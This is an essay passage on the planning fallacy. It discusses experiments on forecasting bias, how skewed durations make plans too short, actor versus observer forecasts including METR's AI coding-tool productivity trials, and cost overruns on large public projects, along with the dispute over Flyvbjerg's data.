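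The evidence that people avoid this bias on new tasks is also mixed. Students slightly overestimated how long the toy castle would take in the first experiment, but underestimated a larger one in the third, forecasting 20.7 minutes and taking 26.3. Both castles may have been familiar tasks to students who had played with such toys as children.

### The wish to finish early

People may underestimate how long a task will take because they want it done soon, as when a student who wants a free weekend predicts that an essay will be finished by Friday. In the thesis *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation and Directional Motivation on the Optimistic Bias*, MacDonald hypothesized that a reward for finishing quickly would make people's forecasts more optimistic and that a reward for forecasting accurately would make them less so. Participants first completed two timed anagram tasks, which gave them recent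 evidence of their own speed. If their forecasts still shifted with the reward, the shift would be hard to attribute to a lack of information.

The best-known experiments on how incentives affect forecasts date from 1997. *Optimal Time-Inconsistent Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Papakonstantinou and Parker, 2016) cites an article by Byram in which incentives to finish quickly made forecasts more optimistic. It cites both Byram and an article by Buehler, Griffin and MacDonald for the finding that incentives for accuracy made forecasts less optimistic. In the earlier Waterloo study, warning students that someone would check their forecasts did not make the forecasts less optimistic, so a warning without a reward may be too weak.

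In an economic model by Brunnermeier and colleagues, people benefit from some optimism about how much work lies ahead. Believing that there is little left to do makes them feel better now, but it also leads them to put off too much and cram it in later. The best belief is therefore somewhat optimistic. It becomes more optimistic when people are rewarded for finishing quickly, and less so when they are rewarded for forecasting accurately. The model also implies that people will set themselves deadlines, but that these will spread the work less evenly than deadlines set by somebody else.

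*Motivated Procrastination*, a working paper from the research network CESifo, reports a more direct test of the link between optimism and delay. Participants had four weeks to complete a tedious task of unknown length, and the researchers varied how much room they had to persuade themselves that it would be short. The paper reports that those with more room became more optimistic, and that this optimism led them to put off more of the work. An optimistic forecast can therefore help to cause the delay that makes it wrong. For example, someone who expects an essay to take two days, and so starts two days before it is due, has no time to recover if it takes three.

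But incentives can change the work as well as the forecast, so people who will earn more by finishing quickly may sensibly expect to work faster. Their forecasts show wishful thinking only if the incentive shortens them by more than it shortens the actual times. Even a clear effect of incentives would not show that wishes cause the ordinary bias, which also occurs without a reward. Roy accepts that motives sometimes affect both memories and forecasts, but argues that features of the task, such as its length and familiarity, often produce the same bias on their own.

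Roy also thinks optimism is too comfortable an explanation for underestimates. People readily say they were over-optimistic, and research he cites found that they believe they should be more optimistic than they are. People who are rather proud of their optimism have little reason to look for another cause, such as a wrong idea of how long the job took last time.

### Why sensible forecasts add up to too little

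A plan can also be too short even when the forecast for every step is reasonable. As Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen put it, two plus two is usually more than four, because durations are skewed towards long delays.

Suppose that a job has five independent steps, done one after another, and that each has a median duration of 2 days, so that it is as likely to take longer as to take less. Suppose also that the durations are *lognormal*, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve, and that the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.8. Each step then has about a 19 per cent chance of taking less than 1 day and the same chance of taking more than 4. The quick outcome saves less than two days, while the slow one costs more than two and sometimes far more. The long delays pull the mean above the median:

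mean = median × e^(0.8²/2) = 2 × e^0.32 ≈ 2.75 days.

The five medians add up to 10 days, but the expected total is 5 × 2.75, or about 13.8 days. On average the job takes 38 per cent longer than a plan made from the medians. This is true even if the steps are not independent, because the mean of a total is always the sum of the means. Medians of skewed durations generally don't add up this way.

The chance that all five steps finish within their medians is 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 3 per cent. The job can still finish within 10 days if quick steps make up for slow ones, which happens about 27 per cent of the time. If five people each did one step at the same time, a quick step could not make up for a slow one, so the chance of finishing within 2 days would be only 3 per cent.

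The result is worse if the planner uses the most likely duration for each step. If a step's duration is lognormal, this is the median times e^(−0.8²), or about 1.1 days. The comparison below shows the results of adding up different figures for the same five steps.

| Figure used for each step | One step (days) | Five steps added (days) | Jobs finished within that total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely duration | 1.1 | 5.3 | about 1% |
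| Median | 2.0 | 10.0 | about 27% |
| Mean | 2.8 | 13.8 | about 59% |
| Duration exceeded one time in ten | 5.6 | 27.9 | about 97% |

This planner knows exactly how variable each step is, unlike the planner in Kahneman and Tversky's building example, and errs only by adding the wrong figures. The planner can correct this by adding each step's mean instead, or by comparing the whole job with whole past jobs.

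Skew probably explains part of many overruns, but it can't explain all of the students' errors. A forecast at the median should succeed half the time, yet in each of the first four Waterloo studies fewer than half of the students finished by their forecasts. They might have been adding up steps in their heads, which would lower the success rate as in the table. But adding up bad cases raises it. A planner who allowed for a one-in-ten delay at each of the five steps would almost always finish in time, because the steps are very unlikely to all go badly together. The thesis students missed even their worst-case dates about half the time, so their idea of a bad case must have been too mild.

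Skew also explains very little of the underestimation when durations vary only modestly. In Thomas and König's first experiment, students who had never done the essay before forecast 15.6 minutes on average and took 33.8, and the standard deviation of the actual times was 9.9. If those times were lognormal, their mean would be only about 4 per cent above their median, which is far too small a gap to explain why the students took more than twice as long as they forecast.

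### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these causes can work together. Someone who wants to finish early may focus on the plan and treat every past delay as an exception. Buehler and colleagues suggest that people are most likely to dismiss their past experience when they dislike what it implies. Someone else may consider past tasks but remember them as shorter than they were. Either person may then add up the most likely duration of each step, which lowers the estimate further.

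If faulty memory is the main problem, giving people accurate records of their own past work should be enough to improve their forecasts. If people instead explain their lateness away, the records should change little until something makes them seem relevant. The existing experiments can't settle this because they test the two explanations on different kinds of forecast. Roy and colleagues gave people accurate durations for short tasks, while Buehler and colleagues had students recall how close to their deadlines they had finished. Researchers could compare the explanations on the same task by giving students a true record of their past finishing dates and having only some of them link it to the next assignment.

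Very short tasks help to separate memory from motivation as explanations for underestimation. If the cause were a general wish to be finished, people should also forecast too little time for a one-minute task, but they tend to forecast too much. Roy and Christenfeld found that people also remember such tasks as taking longer than they did, which is what the memory account predicts.

If wishes or excuses cause the bias, people should show less of it when forecasting someone else's work, because they usually gain nothing from believing in an early date and have no lateness of their own to excuse. They should still underestimate if they misremember how long that kind of task takes.

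## Do outsiders forecast other people's work better?

Buehler and colleagues suggest that the planning fallacy disappears when people forecast someone else's work. They point out that few academics are surprised when a colleague's journal review arrives late, or when a colleague's house renovation takes twice as long as promised. They tested the idea in the last of their five studies.

### Strangers forecast the same tutorial

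The researchers recruited 123 undergraduates as observers and matched each with a student of the same sex from the control group of their fourth study. These students had forecast when they would finish a computer tutorial. Psychologists call the people who do the task *actors*. There were 41 actors, so each had three observers.

Every observer read the actor's age, sex and main subject, the instructions for the tutorial, the deadline and the actor's own forecast. One of the three also read the thoughts the actor had written down while forecasting, which were mostly plans. Another read when the actor had finished similar assignments, and the third read both. The observers then predicted as accurately as they could when the actor would finish, and wrote down their own thoughts.

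| | Actors | Observers shown plans | Observers shown past times | Observers shown both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast (days) | 5.5 | 8.0 | 8.8 | 8.7 |
| Mean signed error (days) | −1.3 | +1.2 | +2.0 | +1.9 |
| Mean absolute error (days) | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Finished by the forecast time | 29% | 66% | 68% | 71% |
| Correlation of forecast and actual | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Mentioned possible problems | 10% | 59% | 34% | 37% |

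The actors expected to take 5.5 days on average and took 6.8. The observers expected them to take 8.5, so the observers overestimated by slightly more than the actors underestimated. The observers were no more accurate. They missed by 2.7 days on average and the actors by 1.8, a difference that could be due to chance. Far more of the tutorials were finished by the observers' dates, but only because the observers had allowed more time.

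The actors' and observers' forecasts average 7.0 days, which is almost exactly right, but only because the two groups happened to err in opposite directions by similar amounts.

The observers relied heavily on the deadline. With a one-week deadline, observers forecast 5.1 days and actors forecast 3.6. With a two-week deadline, observers forecast 11.7 days and actors forecast 7.4. The observers expected the actor to finish about two days before either deadline, which is a reasonable guess about students. It was too late here because these students finished the tutorial much earlier than they said they usually finished such work. Buehler and colleagues therefore don't expect observers to be too pessimistic in general. If the actors had been slower than usual, observers who relied on their history would have underestimated how long the work would take.

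Information about past finishing times made little difference. Observers who saw only the actor's plans forecast 8.0 days, and those who saw only past times forecast 8.8. The researchers had predicted this direction and used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. Even so, the difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level. In a two-tailed test, the probability of so large a difference by chance would be about 12 per cent. When the researchers compared the plans-only group with the other two groups combined, the difference was significant at the 5 per cent level, but again only in a one-tailed test.

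The gap between the actors and the observers who read their plans is much larger. These observers forecast 2.5 days more than the actors did, although nobody had told them how the actors' earlier assignments had gone. Something other than the record of past work must have made them cautious.

In their written thoughts, 93 per cent of the actors described their plans and 10 per cent mentioned possible problems. Among the observers who saw only those plans, 59 per cent mentioned possible problems and 27 per cent mentioned the actor's character. Buehler and colleagues suggest that the actors were working out how to finish the tutorial, while the observers were judging whether to believe someone else's forecast.

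The study can't confirm this, because every observer judged the actor's forecast. The observers also knew little about the actor's other commitments that week, so they may have been cautious only because they couldn't have made a detailed plan.

### When observers are just as optimistic

Roy, Christenfeld and Jones (2012), in *Actors, observers, and the estimation of task duration*, list five earlier studies relevant to this question. Only two found that actors were more optimistic than observers: the tutorial study and a study by Newby-Clark and colleagues (2000). The 2000 study also had observers read part of what the actors had written while forecasting.

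The other three studies found no difference in bias. In a 1997 study by Byram, people forecast about the same time for themselves as others did for an average person doing the same task. Jørgensen reported in 2004 that people who were going to work on a software project made more accurate forecasts than people who were not, and were no more biased. The remaining study, by Pamela Hinds, was about experts and beginners.

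Roy and colleagues thought that imagining an absent or hypothetical person might differ from watching a real one, so they put the actor and observer in the same room. Pairs of students sat across a table, and a coin flip decided which one would be the actor and do a task. Some actors counted out 250 sheets of paper, and others looked for spelling errors in a one-page story. In half of the pairs, both students privately estimated beforehand how long the actor would take. In the other half, they estimated afterwards how long the actor had taken.

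The observers' forecasts had the same bias as the actors'. Counting the paper took a median of 7.0 minutes, while the median forecast was 5.0 for actors and 4.0 for observers. The spelling task took a median of 4.0 minutes, while the median forecast was 5.5 for actors and 6.0 for observers. With 106 usable pairs, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a moderate difference in bias between actors and observers.

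The actors did know something about their own speed that the observers didn't. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.38 with the actual times, compared with −0.06 for the observers' forecasts. After a few minutes with an actor, an observer could not tell whether that person would be fast or slow.

These results fit the view that people misjudge how long a kind of task takes, whoever is doing it. They conflict with the tutorial study less than they seem to, because counting paper starts at once and takes a few minutes, while the students had a week or two to put off their tutorial. Observers may be better at predicting other people's procrastination than at estimating how fast they work.

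A hospital study suggests people can also be more optimistic about the parts of a job that depend on others. Katt, Tawfik and colleagues (2021), in *The Planning Fallacy in the Orthopedic Operating Room*, asked nine surgeons to forecast their operating time and the total time in the room for 759 cases. The surgeons did not underestimate their operating time, but they underestimated the total by 17.3 per cent. The total includes preparation and other work before and after the operation, much of which other staff do. It also includes more chances for waiting, so the surgeons may have overlooked delays rather than misjudged their colleagues.

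### Experts who forecast for beginners

In a 1999 study, Hinds asked people to forecast how long a beginner would take to learn to use a mobile phone or build a Lego model. Roy and colleagues report that the forecasts were too short. The participants also remembered their own first attempt as quicker than it had been, which fits the memory account of underestimation.

The short forecasts are an example of the *curse of knowledge*, the difficulty of ignoring what you know when judging someone who doesn't know it. According to the training company OpenSesame, Hinds found that the more expertise people had, the more they underestimated how long beginners would take. A company blog is a weak source for the size or reliability of that effect, but the claim is plausible because experts no longer notice most of the steps where beginners get stuck.

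Expertise can also make people worse at judging performances they have already seen, where no forecast is needed. Larson and Billeter (2017), in *Adaptation and Fallibility in Experts' Judgments of Novice Performers*, studied the kind of evaluation that competition judges make and found that more skilled performers can be less accurate judges of novices.

Experts are not always worse at forecasting other people's work, though. The software professionals Jørgensen studied were more accurate about a project they were going to work on, which suggests that knowing the particular job helps. But an experienced developer may understand a program very well and still misjudge how long a trainee will need to change it.

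### Developers, economists and AI tools

In a trial of AI coding tools, outside experts were more optimistic than the people doing the work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which took place at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen developers listed real tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a random draw then decided whether they could use AI for it. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

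| Forecaster | Expected or estimated effect of AI on time | Difference from the result (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, before the tasks | 24% less | 43 |
| Developers, after the study | 20% less | 39 |
| 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less | 57 |
| 34 economists | 39% less | 58 |
| Measured result | 19% more | |

The developers expected AI to save them time, but the tasks took longer when they could use it. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the slowdown was 2 to 39 per cent, so its size is uncertain. At the end of the study, the developers still believed that AI had helped. This may be partly because nobody did the same task twice, so a developer who fixed a bug in two hours with AI never saw how long it would have taken without it.

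The developers misjudged how AI would affect their speed, but they were fairly good at telling long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it wasn't. Becker and colleagues think over-optimism about AI probably contributed to the slowdown. The developers were free to work without AI whenever they thought it would not help, so they could have avoided some of the delay if they had judged the tools correctly.

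The economists and machine-learning experts had read a detailed description of the trial, and the researchers offered them up to $50 or $100 for an accurate forecast. Although they were outsiders, with no tasks of their own to finish and no late work to excuse, they overestimated the benefit of AI by more than the developers did.

One possible reason is that the published evidence was favourable. Two earlier experiments with artificial coding tasks had reported that AI made programmers 56 and 21 per cent faster. An expert who started from those results would have been taking the outside view, but with a poor reference class. The earlier tasks were small and self-contained, whereas these developers worked on projects they already knew well, which averaged more than a million lines of code.

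The trial measured beliefs about how much a tool helps, not when a project will be finished, so it isn't strictly a test of the planning fallacy. It is relevant here because the people doing the work and the outsiders made the same kind of error about the same tasks.

### Newer tools and the 2026 follow-up

The slowdown occurred with tools from early 2025 and may have disappeared since. In August 2025 METR began a second experiment, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new developers used newer tools. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the original developers 18 per cent less time with AI (confidence interval: 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Tasks took the new developers an estimated 4 per cent less time (15 per cent less to 9 per cent more).

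METR considers these figures unreliable and believes the true savings are probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 by hand. If such forecasts were right, the experiment left out the tasks on which AI helped most. But developers had made similar forecasts before the first trial.

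An outside reanalysis suggests that the forecasts contain some information. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a speed-up of 6 per cent across all tasks and 12 per cent on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Like the thesis students, the developers may have ranked tasks correctly even when they were wrong about the average.

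People still report much larger gains than the experiments have measured. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times. These answers can't be compared directly with the experiment because the people, tools and questions differed. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

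METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR weakly favors the explanation that its staff lowered their answers because they knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement. The staff might also have lowered their answers too far, or AI might help less with their work.

METR recommends that AI companies ask managers or productivity researchers about the gains, because they may be less biased than the employees themselves. The outside experts in the 2025 trial made worse forecasts than the developers, which gives some reason to doubt this. But unlike the economists in that trial, a manager can see what a team has produced.

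An AI system can also act as the outsider. For METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a language model read 5,305 transcripts of work with a coding tool and estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. Compared with the time that seven METR staff had spent, these estimates implied time savings of 1.5 to 13 times. The researcher believed the true increase in productivity was substantially lower.

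### Groups and imagined onlookers

Asking several people for a forecast does not necessarily make it as cautious as an outsider's, especially if they all work on the project. Buehler, Messervey and Griffin reported in 2005 that people were more optimistic about a group project after discussing it together than they had been individually. The discussion drew their attention to how they would succeed. Buehler and colleagues had already raised the possibility of this effect among the engineers who, forecasting as a group, underestimated repair times at power stations.

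The presence of other people can also affect a forecast. Roy and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Pezzo, Pezzo and Stone in which forecasting in front of others made people more biased and less accurate, perhaps because they wanted to look competent. Roy and colleagues saw no such effect when they compared their paper-counting pairs with people who had done the task alone in an earlier experiment, possibly because counting paper is too dull a skill for people to want to show off.

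People can also take an observer's viewpoint on their own work. In research published in 2012, Buehler, Griffin, Lam and Deslauriers asked people to picture themselves doing an upcoming task, either through their own eyes or as an onlooker would see them. Those who took the onlooker's viewpoint thought more about obstacles and predicted later finishing times, and their predictions were less biased. The exercise gave them no new information about the task, so a change in what people attend to may be enough to make them more cautious.

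### What makes an observer cautious?

Having no stake in the work does not seem to be enough to prevent excessive optimism. The students who watched someone count paper had nothing to gain from a short forecast, and the economists could earn money by being accurate, but both groups were too optimistic. Research on incentives suggests that wanting to finish early may still make people more optimistic about their own work.

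Observers seem to be more cautious when they examine someone's forecast or plan than when they estimate a duration from scratch. In the tutorial study, every observer saw the actor's own forecast, and in the study by Newby-Clark and colleagues, the observers read part of what the actors had written while forecasting. Evaluating a forecast or plan may prompt people to look for ways it could fail. To test this, researchers could give two groups of observers the same plan, then ask one group to judge whether the actor will meet the date and the other to draw up a schedule for the actor. If evaluation produces the caution, the first group should forecast later dates.

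Observers' forecasts probably also depend on what they already believe about the kind of work. Most students know that other students finish close to the deadline, so an observer who knows nothing about a particular student can still forecast cautiously. In early 2025, it was not common knowledge that AI tools could slow down experienced developers, and the available studies suggested the opposite. People who rate an AI agent's work may likewise have little experience of how often a promising step leads nowhere.

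## How large are overruns on big projects?

The studies of students and developers compared forecast times with actual times. On large public projects, researchers usually compare costs, because there is an approved budget before the work starts and a final bill at the end. Finding both figures is slow, because the accounts of a big project may span ten financial years or more and seldom show how the total changed, and private owners often keep theirs secret.

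For *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl spent four years collecting cost figures for 258 road, rail, bridge and tunnel projects in 20 countries. The projects were worth about $90 billion at 1995 prices.

### What counts as an overrun

Flyvbjerg's group compares the budget at the time of the decision to build with the construction costs in the accounts at completion. It leaves out interest, running costs and maintenance because comparable figures are hard to find. When no estimate from the time of the decision is available, the researchers use the closest one they have, which is usually later. Later estimates tend to be more accurate, so this makes some overruns look smaller than they were.

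The budget and the final cost have to be in constant prices. Suppose a city budgets $100 million for a bridge and pays $140 million, but construction prices have meanwhile risen by 25 per cent. In the prices of the budget year, the bridge cost $112 million, so the overrun was 12 per cent, not 40. *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Cantarelli, Molin and colleagues, 2012) gives the choice between nominal and constant prices as the main reason why studies report different averages. For example, *Cost Overruns in Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (Cantarelli, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2010) reports that a 1973 study by Merewitz put the average overrun on infrastructure at a little over 50 per cent. Merewitz had not corrected his figures for inflation.

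### The 258 transport projects

In the 2002 sample, 86 per cent of projects cost more than forecast. If overestimates and underestimates had been equally likely, the chance of a result this lopsided would have been less than one in a thousand. The average overrun was 27.6 per cent. Rail projects overran by an average of 44.7 per cent, bridges and tunnels by 33.8 per cent, and roads by 20.4 per cent.

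The overall average depends heavily on the mix of projects, and 167 of the 258 were roads. With equal numbers of the three types, the average would have been 33 per cent. Flyvbjerg and colleagues say that pooling the types is strictly inappropriate, so the separate averages are more suitable.

Those averages differ in precision. If the projects were a random sample, the published figures would imply 95 per cent confidence intervals of about 16 to 25 per cent for roads, 35 to 55 per cent for rail, and 12 to 56 per cent for bridges and tunnels, of which there were only 33. High-speed rail seemed to have larger overruns than other rail, and tunnels larger overruns than bridges, but there were too few of each to be sure.

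Europe and North America had similar overall average overruns, at 25.7 and 23.6 per cent. The average elsewhere was 64.6 per cent, but it is based on only 16 rail projects in Japan and ten developing countries.

The forecasts did not seem to improve over time. The projects finished between 1927 and 1998, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no trend across the 111 with a known year of decision to build (p = 0.22) or the 246 with a known year of completion (p = 0.28). They concluded that underestimation was on the same scale as it had been 10, 30 and 70 years earlier. That conclusion is a little stronger than the tests support, because overruns vary so much that a modest improvement could go undetected in a sample of one or two hundred projects. A large improvement would probably have shown up.

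The researchers took every project for which they could get data, 343 in all, rather than a random sample. They rejected 85, some because construction had not finished and others because nobody could tell them whether the costs were in current or constant prices. They believe the remaining sample understates overruns, because well-managed projects tend to keep better records and managers of embarrassing projects have a reason to withhold theirs. Data from Sweden's national auditor support this: the roads in that subsample overran by significantly more than roads in the sample as a whole.

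Selection can also make overruns look larger than they are. Some of the data came from earlier studies, including Peter Hall's book *Great Planning Disasters*, which probably over-represents projects that went badly.

### Too few passengers

Railways also often carry fewer passengers than forecast. Flyvbjerg reports that on 25 rail projects, passenger traffic in the first full year was 51.4 per cent below forecast on average, so the forecasts were about twice the actual traffic. Forecasts were too high for nine in ten of the projects. Bangkok's Skytrain, an elevated railway that cost $2 billion, attracted less than half the traffic forecast, and its platforms were too long for its shortened trains.

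Forecasts of road traffic did not have this bias. On 183 road projects, traffic was 9.5 per cent above forecast on average, and forecasts were too low about as often as they were too high. But half of them were wrong by more than 20 per cent.

Flyvbjerg had figures for both cost and traffic for twelve urban rail projects. The average cost overrun was 40.3 per cent and the average traffic shortfall was 47.8 per cent. A railway with exactly those errors would cost about 2.7 times as much per passenger as planned.

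Optimistic forecasts can lead a city to choose the wrong project, because some forecasts are further off than others. Planners sometimes defend these forecasts on the grounds that every project has them, so the best project will still rank first. This would be true if all forecasts were wrong by the same proportion, but the standard deviation of the errors was 28 percentage points for rail traffic and 44 for road traffic. Suppose one metro expects 100,000 passengers a day and another expects 80,000. If the first falls short by 60 per cent and the second by 30 per cent, they will carry 40,000 and 56,000, and a city that chose the first will have built the less used one.

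### The larger database

The group has continued to add projects, and in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021) analysed 2,062 public projects from 104 countries, dating from 1927 to 2013. Most have data on only costs or only benefits, and 327 have both. Benefits are whatever the planners forecast, such as passenger numbers, usually for the first year of operation.

| Project type | Projects with cost data | Mean cost overrun | Projects with benefit data | Mean benefit shortfall |
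|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dams | 243 | 96% | 84 | 11% |
| Bus rapid transit | 6 | 41% | 4 | 58% |
| Rail | 264 | 40% | 74 | 34% |
| Tunnels | 48 | 36% | 23 | 19% |
| Power plants | 100 | 36% | 23 | 6% |
| Buildings | 24 | 36% | 20 | 1% |
| Bridges | 49 | 32% | 26 | 4% |
| Roads | 869 | 24% | 532 | 4% |
| All | 1,603 | 39% | 786 | 6% |

(The text of the article gives 85 per cent for dams, but only the 96 per cent in its table agrees with the overall average of 39 per cent.)

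The averages for rail and roads are close to those from 2002, although the samples are about five times as large. The rail traffic shortfall fell from 51 to 34 per cent, which suggests that the 25 earlier projects were unusually bad or that the newer ones are of a different kind. Flyvbjerg and Bester again found no improvement over time.

When a new railway attracts fewer passengers than forecast in its first year, traffic often fails to catch up later, even after people have had time to change their habits. More than five years after the Channel tunnel between Britain and France opened, it had 45 per cent of the train passengers forecast for its opening year, and after 20 years the numbers had still not reached the forecasts.

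In 80 per cent of cases, higher benefits did not compensate for a cost overrun. The Great Belt road bridge in Denmark was an exception. It cost 45 per cent more than forecast, but its benefits were 90 per cent higher than forecast, and it made a profit. A railway forecast to return $1.50 of benefits for every dollar of cost would return about 71 cents if its costs and benefits both missed their forecasts by the average amount for rail.

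Big projects also run late. In *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why*, Flyvbjerg (2014) cites preliminary results in which dams took 45 per cent longer than planned on average. In an earlier study of major construction projects, each extra year was associated with another 4.64 percentage points of cost overrun. Delay itself causes some of this overrun, but a problem such as bad ground may also make a project both late and expensive.

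### When a few projects dominate the average

Most overruns are moderate, but a few are enormous. The Sydney Opera House cost about 15 times its forecast, an overrun of 1,400 per cent. When such extremes are much more common than under a bell curve, the distribution has a *heavy tail*, and its average can be a poor guide to the typical project.

All 19 Olympic Games from 1960 to 2016 with usable cost figures overran, by an average of 156 per cent. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (Flyvbjerg, Stewart and Budzier, 2016) compared the costs in each host city's bid with the final costs of staging the Games and building the venues, leaving out general infrastructure such as roads and airports. Usable figures were missing for the other 11 Summer and Winter Games in that period, and those for Rio 2016 were still projections.

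At the average overrun, a host city would pay about two and a half times its bid, but a few very large overruns raise that average. Only 9 of the 19 Games overran by more than 100 per cent, so the median overrun was at most 100 per cent. Montreal 1976 overran by 720 per cent, and without it the average would fall to about 125 per cent. Montreal, Lake Placid 1980 (324 per cent), Sochi 2014 (289 per cent) and Barcelona 1992 (266 per cent) together account for more than half of the sum of all 19 percentages. The other 15 Games overran by about 91 per cent on average.

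According to Flyvbjerg's 2014 overview, about one large IT project in six is an outlier, and the outliers overrun their budgets by 200 per cent on average. If the other five in every six finished exactly on budget, the average overrun would be 33 per cent, even though most projects would have no overrun and the outliers would cost three times their budgets on average.

| Project type | Mean overrun | Median overrun | Spread or tail |
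|---|---|---|---|
| Roads (2002 sample) | 20% | not reported | standard deviation of 30 points |
| Bridges and tunnels (2002 sample) | 34% | not reported | standard deviation of 62 points |
| Rail (2002 sample) | 45% | not reported | standard deviation of 38 points |
| Olympic Games | 156% | 100% or less | 47% of Games above 100%, highest 720% |
| Large IT projects, if all but the outliers finish on budget | 33% | 0% | one in six, averaging 200% |

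Even among ordinary public works, a few projects have cost overruns far larger than the rest. Flyvbjerg and Bester report that their cost data have a *skewness* of 23.2, a measure of lopsidedness that is zero for a bell curve. As a simplified example, a sample of 1,603 projects would have a skewness of about 23 if 1,600 of them had the same modest overrun and the other three shared one huge overrun.

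A ministry that pays for hundreds of similar roads needs to know the mean overrun, because its total bill will include the bad cases as well as the good ones. A city building its only metro will probably do better than the mean, but it could do far worse, and it has no other metros to balance the loss. It needs to know the median and the risk of an extreme overrun.

A heavy tail also makes the mean hard to estimate. If a small sample contains no extreme project, its average will be too low, and adding one more project can change it drastically. This is a reason for caution about Olympic trends. The typical overrun fell from 166 to 51 per cent after the organisers introduced a programme for passing on knowledge between Games. The difference was statistically significant, but it is based on few Games, and Sochi's overrun came after the programme had begun.

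### One project, two baselines

Every overrun also depends on which estimate the researcher starts from. The Suez Canal, completed in 1869, cost 20 times its earliest estimate and three times the estimate for the year before construction began. If we set the final cost at 100, the earliest estimate was 5 and the later one about 33:

overrun from the earliest estimate = (100 − 5) / 5 = 1,900 per cent

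overrun from the later estimate = (100 − 33.3) / 33.3 = 200 per cent

Both figures are correct. The estimate had already risen nearly sevenfold before construction began, and only the first figure includes that increase.

An overrun can look like a saving if it is measured against a late enough estimate. London won the 2012 Summer Games in 2005 with a cost estimate that the organisers roughly doubled two years later. The final cost was slightly below the new budget, and the organisers announced that the Games had cost less than planned. Compared with the estimate in the bid, the Games cost nearly twice as much, though the overrun was somewhat smaller if part of the increase was inflation.

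Managers understandably prefer to measure overruns from a later budget. *Megaprojects and Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Bruzelius and Rothengatter, 2003) records a complaint from the company in charge of the Great Belt link and the Øresund link between Denmark and Sweden. Its management wanted to start from a budget drawn up after politicians had approved design changes, for example to protect the environment, and after the project companies had taken over. It's reasonable not to blame managers for decisions others made before they arrived, but the politicians who voted for the links did so on the basis of the earlier figures.

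Even the decision to build can be hard to date. A government may commit itself in practice years before the formal vote, and the earlier estimate is usually lower. Measuring from the vote then gives a smaller overrun than measuring from the actual commitment.

Published figures for the same project can differ for reasons like these, so comparing them is risky without checking how each was calculated. For example, Flyvbjerg put the overrun on Boston's Big Dig, a road tunnel scheme, at 275 per cent in 2005 and 220 per cent in 2014.

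### The dispute over the data

In *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018) argued that the 2002 paper's sample did not represent transport projects in general, that its early baseline inflated the overruns, and that it made no sense to compare the accuracy of estimates from countries with different laws, technologies and ways of funding projects. They called the claim that nine in ten projects overrun a "canard". Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) replied in a similarly harsh tone in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*.

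The two sides disagree less about baselines than they seem to. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui prefer to measure overruns from the budget at the time of the contract. Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept that baseline for judging whether contractors keep to their price. They measure from the decision to build because they want to know whether the people who approved the project had accurate information, and a contract signed later can't have informed them. The critics' baseline is suited to a different question, so it does not show that the 2002 figures are too high.

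The critics have a stronger case on sampling. The 2002 paper had already said that its projects were probably not representative, as the reply points out. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui calculated that a representative sample would have needed 383 projects, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues answered that any sample is large enough if it gives a statistically significant result. A significant result shows that the average overrun in such projects is above zero, but it does not make the sample representative. If the researchers' way of finding projects favours bad ones, or good ones, a bigger sample collected in the same way will have the same bias.

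The reply also says that databases of 806 and then 2,062 projects have confirmed the original results. This is not independent confirmation, because Flyvbjerg's group assembled both databases and both include the original 258 projects. Outsiders can't easily check the data either, because project owners often release their figures only if the researchers keep them confidential.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues are more convincing when they criticize the rival evidence. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui cited five studies of highway projects in four US states as larger and more reliable. The average project in those studies cost between about $1 million and $5 million, compared with $349 million in Flyvbjerg's sample, and all five studies measured overruns against the contract price. Two deliberately selected projects with overruns, so they can't be used to estimate how common overruns are.

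The critics also relied on a report by the Grattan Institute. The institute, an Australian think tank, had reported that most Australian transport projects finished close to their announced costs. In its main data set of 542 projects, 34 per cent overran. According to Flyvbjerg and colleagues, however, the institute had removed 56 of the projects with the largest overruns and assumed that the 68 per cent of projects without early cost data had no early overruns. The institute's researchers collected data on another 51 projects by hand, and 65 per cent of those overran. Love himself, with other colleagues, had earlier studied 58 Australian transport projects and found that 95 per cent overran, even though they measured overruns from the contract.

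The share of Australian projects that overrun is 34, 65 or 95 per cent, depending on the sample. Overruns appear to be a serious problem in all three samples, but the range is a good reason not to assume that the 86 per cent figure applies everywhere.

Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) argued in a second article, *On de-bunking 'fake news' in a post truth era*, that the data behind the planning-fallacy explanation of overruns reflect flaws in the method. An inflated average overrun would weaken that explanation. Even an accurate average would not prove it, because we can't tell from a high final cost what the forecasters believed.

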